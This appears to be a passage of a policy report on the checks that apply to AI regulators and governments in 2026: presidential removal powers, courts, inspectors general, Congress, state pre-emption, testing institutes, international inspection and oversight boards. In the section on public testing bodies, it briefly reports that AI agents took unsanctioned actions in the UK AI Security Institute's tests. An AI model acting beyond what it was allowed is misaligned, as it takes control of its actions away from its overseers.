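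The EU's AI Act also sets looser rules for public bodies in areas that it does cover. Police can use live facial recognition in public places for certain purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and they register their high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public can't see. Each country decides whether its authorities can be fined. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, the Dutch tax authority would have to meet strict requirements for a high-risk benefits system, but the Dutch army would not have to meet them for a system that chose targets.

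### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has put an intelligence chief in charge of coordinating its AI policy. On 4 October 2026, five days after six companies signed the White House Accord, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton. Trump presented it as a follow-up to the accord, though he did not say it would enforce the companies' promises.

Clayton holds both jobs. He became director of national intelligence on 3 August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. In that post he advises the president on intelligence, coordinates the intelligence agencies and oversees their shared budget. Before that he was, in order, a corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairman of the board of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, and chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has never worked in the technology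 industry, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) pointed out.

The Force's task is to coordinate. It is supposed to keep America in the lead, protect Americans' interests, and handle the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

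Trump did not announce any power for the Force to inspect a model, fine a company or halt a release, and a president cannot create such powers without some basis in law. But some of its members have powers through their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. Emil Michael can influence which developers the Pentagon buys from.

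Michael's membership creates a clear conflict. He negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo that called it a threat, and still defends the designation in public. He now helps coordinate policy towards Anthropic and all its competitors. Another member, Scott Kupor, runs the government's personnel office and used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

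The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump chose Clayton for both of his posts and can dismiss him from either. Madison's tests of independence are who appoints an overseer and who pays it, and by these tests the Force is not independent of the president. That is normal for a body that advises him, but it would become a serious weakness if companies or Congress treated the Force as a neutral judge of which models are safe.

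Clayton has also taken a position on the main question his report must address. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that in September he rejected calls for a pause, saying that no American should think it "a good strategy". The day before Trump announced the Force, Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He may be right, but the Force has to both promote a technology and assess its dangers, as the old Atomic Energy Commission did.

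There is a case for choosing Clayton. Intelligence agencies know more than anyone else in government about foreign attempts to steal models, and a cabinet-level official can get the president's attention in a way that the Commerce Department's small testing centre can't. Clayton also has experience regulating a powerful industry. The securities commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he was chairman.

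His office is the bigger problem, because the agencies he coordinates could use the kind of surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. Wiblin argued that the most dangerous arrangement would give control over AI companies to the people who already control the military and the intelligence services, and he preferred to leave that control with states such as California. The Force falls well short of that arrangement because it can't give the companies orders, but it does bring senior Pentagon and intelligence officials into one body that deals with AI developers for the president. If Congress later gives the government power to halt models, it could avoid Wiblin's scenario by giving that power to an agency outside the Force.

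## What checks governments and regulators

Congress could give the power to halt AI models to an agency separate from the Super Intelligence Force, but it can no longer stop the president from dismissing that agency's leaders without cause. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that a president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026). The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had removed from the Federal Trade Commission. Since 1935, Congress had been able to allow dismissal only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Court made an exception only for the Federal Reserve.

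*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court majority wanted voters to know whom to blame when an agency fails, which is easier if the president controls every agency. But voters cannot vote out a president who is in a final term. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, observed that the agencies' powers "still exist; they have just been reassigned to the President". The remaining checks on a regulator therefore have to come mostly from outside the executive branch.

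### Courts

A company that objects to a regulator's order can ask a court to review it. American judges mainly ask whether the law gave the agency this power, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether its evidence and reasons support the decision. They usually work from the file the agency compiled. They can cancel the order, send it back to the agency to reconsider, or suspend it while the case continues.

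How closely judges review an agency's decisions depends on how much they defer to it. From 1984 to 2024, they accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law if it was reasonable. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the 1984 decision establishing this practice, as admitting during the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. On technical facts, they still tend to ask whether the agency's conclusion was plausible, not whether it was correct.

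Two other Supreme Court rulings could limit a future AI regulator. One requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress before they decide questions of great economic or political significance, so a regulator probably could not infer a power to halt frontier models from a vague duty to protect the public. The other gives companies accused of securities fraud a right to a jury trial before they pay civil penalties. If judges extend that right to AI penalties, the regulator will have to go through the ordinary courts to fine companies.

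Judicial review slows agencies even when nobody sues, because they spend years preparing for lawsuits. Caputo cites a recent change to the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. A limit on AI models that took three years to write could be out of date before it applied.

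Delay matters most when a regulator wants to halt a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt costs the developer $5 million a day and that a dangerous model does $50 million of harm a day if left running. If the regulator is right about the danger one time in five, leaving the model running does an average of $10 million of harm a day, twice the cost of halting it. In that case it is better to halt the model first and argue afterwards, even though the regulator is usually wrong.

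In this example, however, a 30-day review would cost the developer $150 million. A president could use that loss to punish a company, even with an order that was bound to fail in court. If judges deferred to the regulator, the review would be quicker but would offer less protection against this kind of abuse. As a compromise, judges could defer to the regulator on technical risk but decide for themselves whether the law allows the order and whether the regulator treats similar companies alike. A short deadline for the ruling would also limit the developer's loss.

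Courts are much better at stopping a regulator from doing too much than at making it do enough. A developer facing an order to stop has a strong reason to sue and the money to do it. People who might be harmed if the regulator ignores a dangerous model often can't show an injury yet, and American courts rarely order an agency to enforce a law. Governments can also avoid a ruling, as Australia did when it cancelled the debt of the first person to challenge Robodebt in court. Even when judges rule, they may disagree, as they did about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

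### Watchdogs inside the government

Most large US government departments have an inspector general, who investigates fraud, waste and misconduct in the department and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can demand the department's documents but cannot order it to change anything. The Commerce Department's inspector general could, for example, investigate whether officials had altered the findings of the department's AI testing centre.

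On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general with a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and eight of the officials sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

That September, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not an irreparable harm, and that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. She postponed their other claims until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*.

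The notice is meant to let Congress object before an inspector general leaves. If a president can skip it and the dismissals still stand, the rule does little to restrain him. The lead plaintiff, Robert Storch, had been inspector general of the Defense Department. That office could have examined how the department treated Anthropic a year later, but Storch's successors know they have little protection.

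The president also removed three Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. This expert board examines whether counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance, respect Americans' rights. The dismissals left it with one member, too few to make formal decisions. Two of the three sued, and in May a judge declared their dismissals void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

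On 1 July an appeals court suspended that ruling. According to Bloomberg Law, the court reasoned that only an explicit limit in the law could protect such officials from dismissal, and the law that created the board contains none. The court later put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*. It is now doubtful that even an explicit limit would protect the board's members. The board would have been well placed to advise Congress on the gaps in surveillance law that worried Anthropic.

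The litigation now involves less prominent officials. In November 2026 the appeals court in Washington considered the removal of members of two obscure boards (Birle, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026). Another case concerns two immigration judges and could affect federal workers more widely, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. The government has also created a category of career officials whom it can dismiss at will. If it put the staff who test AI models in that category, they would have a strong reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

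The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer because it belongs to Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by impeachment or a resolution of both houses. The GAO can see most agencies' records, though it has often struggled to get them from intelligence agencies. It can only make recommendations. Congress can weaken it by cutting its budget. In 2025 a House committee proposed a cut of about half, but Congress did not adopt it.

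Caputo wants the GAO and the inspectors general to audit the government's own AI. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Under his proposal, an agency would keep a file on each important system, recording its data, tests, known faults, changes and the officials responsible for it. Judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had confirmed that the agency met set standards.

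This could help control a regulator that uses AI to search developers' records, since judges could not check such a tool themselves. But the presumption would be only as reliable as the auditors. Caputo accepts that the GAO and the inspectors general would need more technical staff, and the 2025 dismissals suggest that the inspectors general would also need more legal protection.

### Congress

Congressional committees can demand documents, question officials in public and refuse an agency money. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records from his own party's administration. According to Lau and colleagues, the records showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of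 the chips had shipped by May.

House Democrats have also opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his export decisions. An inquiry doesn't show that they did, and the department says it followed proper procedure in a related smuggling case. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt AI models, so the secretary's financial interests would matter even more.

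From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance, and the White House's ties with the industry. A committee needs only a simple majority to issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Passing a law over the president's veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

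An administration can also resist a subpoena by claiming that the documents are confidential and arguing in court until the next election. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute officials who refuse to comply. Committees compete with one another too, and some incoming chairs are lobbying against a select panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

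Caputo thinks Congress is structurally unable to oversee the agencies, since members have little time and small staffs. They often rely on what political scientists call "fire alarms", waiting for affected people to complain instead of inspecting agencies routinely. This works when a benefit payment is late, because the recipient notices, but it works badly for a secret test of an AI model, because the people at risk don't know about it. Caputo suggests giving congressional staff an AI tool that answers questions about an agency's records, including the assumptions behind its decisions, though the agency would still choose much of what went into those records.

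### Federal and state governments

The president cannot dismiss a state governor or attorney general, so states are an independent check on both AI developers and federal regulators. The federal government can remove this check through pre-emption, a federal rule that cancels or blocks state laws on the same matter. In general, only Congress or an agency using power Congress gave it can pre-empt state laws.

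Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, could not repeal any state's AI law. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

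On 1 July 2026, two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. In it, the FTC argued that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. A court would have to settle the question, but a company could meanwhile cite the statement as a reason not to comply with a state law.

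Federal pressure may lead states to weaken or abandon AI legislation before any court rules on it. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. In Utah, a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Federal pressure may not have decided either outcome, since technology companies also lobby state lawmakers. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

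In Congress, the proposals have become much kinder to the states:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | No state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | No state laws on how developers build models for three years | Its authors split it into separate bills |
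| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | In committee |
| November 2026 | Rep. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Stricter state laws survive, and weaker ones give way | Summary published, but not the full text |

Trahan's revision would change the federal rule from a maximum into a minimum that states may exceed. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

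The industry argues for a single national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that some online safety laws require websites to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He added that small companies might leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

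The CCIA estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That revenue depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and only a small part of the total is a direct saving.

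Many state laws differ without conflicting. California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but a developer can satisfy both by meeting New York's shorter one. The age-verification laws are harder to reconcile because one may forbid what another requires. A federal law could resolve such contradictions without cancelling every stricter rule.

A federal floor would let states pass stricter laws. Because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country, the strictest large state could in effect decide how everyone's models are trained, including those used by people who cannot vote there. It can also be unclear which law is stricter. If a state requires faster incident reports than the federal law but sets lower fines, a judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

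Despite these drawbacks, keeping several overseers seems worthwhile for the most dangerous models, because after *Slaughter* one president can weaken nearly all the federal overseers at once. States could agree on common definitions and reporting forms, which would save developers much of the paperwork while leaving each attorney general free to sue.

### Public testing bodies

A public body that tests dangerous models can have accidents too. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of the Commerce Department's testing centre, reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions in its own tests. The institute deserves credit for publishing this, but it was reporting on itself, as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face break-in.

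The institute is part of a government department, so a minister answers for it in Parliament. A parliamentary committee can question its staff, and the National Audit Office can examine how it spends its money. Both can check whether the institute followed its own procedures, but few of their staff could judge whether a test environment was secure. Most people with that expertise work for AI developers or for assessors that might want the institute's contracts.

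One solution is an independent investigator like Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which is separate from the aviation regulator and so can criticise it without having to defend earlier decisions of its own. A similar body for AI could investigate incidents at both companies and public institutes. Until one exists, the British and American testing bodies could review each other's test environments, although each might be lenient with a partner whose cooperation it needs.

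### Other countries

Foreign governments already check some national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation safety. The American regulator also assesses its foreign counterparts. In 2021 it found that Mexico's did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the Mexican regulator's rating improved in 2023. This works because countries want access to one another's airports. A country with a large market for AI could similarly refuse models from countries with weak oversight, though it might use safety as an excuse to protect its own developers.

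Nuclear inspections are more intrusive. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, and use cameras and seals to detect any movement between visits. One goal is to detect within a month the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb.

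International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it. North Korea expelled them in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear weapons programme at undeclared sites. The agency then sought wider rights to visit such sites, but each country has to agree to them.

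AI development is harder to inspect because a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so there is no fixed quantity to measure. Chips and data centres are easier to find, but the same chips can train a dangerous model, serve customers or forecast the weather, and counting them does not show how they are being used.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 calculations in about 29 days, so a yearly inspection could easily miss the whole training run. Inspectors would need to monitor the chips continuously, and the developer would worry that they might learn its secrets. If better methods later achieved the same result with a tenth of the computation, the run would take about three days.

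The United States and China, whose companies lead in AI, are among the five countries whose nuclear weapons the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts, and they do not have to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. An AI agreement would require them to accept more intrusion than they do for nuclear material. In their early official contacts on AI, they held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement included no inspections, and an outsider would find it very hard to check whether either country was complying.

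### The press, independent boards and voters

Journalists exposed several of the failures in this report, including the Dutch benefits scandal, but they can't order a government to act. They depend on sources and documents, so a government can obstruct them by prosecuting leakers or classifying its contracts. Advocacy groups can sue and file requests for information, as EPIC does, but many rely on donors with views of their own.

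The essay in Just Security proposes giving such outsiders a more permanent role. Independent oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils" would form a layer of accountability separate from companies and states. The boards would choose their own members through open nominations, and companies would have to obey their decisions. The boards could also issue guidance before any harm occurs, since a body that only responds to complaints would be too slow for AI.

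Its model is Meta's Oversight Board, which has 21 members and began issuing decisions in 2021. When Meta suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol that year, the board upheld the suspension but ruled that it could not be indefinite. Meta then set a limit of two years. In a later case, the board overturned Meta's removal of an anti-scam video that the Taiwanese authorities had posted. The board had less influence in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. It later criticised the company for acting hastily but could not reverse the changes.

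Meta's Oversight Board can correct a decision to remove a post because Meta can restore the post. The release of a dangerous model is much harder to undo, so a similar board for AI would need to see the model beforehand and have the power to delay its release. The Oversight Board's rulings also bind only Meta. A board that checked a government would need powers that only a law could give it, and a later parliament could take those powers away.

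Under the essay's proposal, these bodies would be "answerable only to the public interest". In Bovens's terms this is a weakness, because no person or institution would have the power to question or penalize them. A board that chooses its own members and cannot lose its funding might be independent and still do poor work for years. Fixed terms, published reasons for its decisions and regular outside reviews would make it accountable without giving a company or a minister control over it.

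Funding is the other difficulty. The essay suggests a fund that the whole industry pays into, like those that pay for internet access in remote areas, so that no board depends on one company, as Meta's does. A levy of 0.05% on a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would raise $25 million, two and a half times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. But making companies pay would require a law, which would give the government some influence over the boards meant to watch it. Fixing the rate for ten years would reduce that influence, since officials could not cut the money after a critical report.

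Opinion polls suggest people would welcome checks on both governments and AI companies. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew asked these questions in August 2024, before Trump returned to office and long before the Hugging Face break-in, so opinions may have changed. In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

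Voters can remove a government that oversees AI badly, but each vote has to cover every other issue too. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. They next choose a president in November 2028, and by then developers may have trained several more generations of models.
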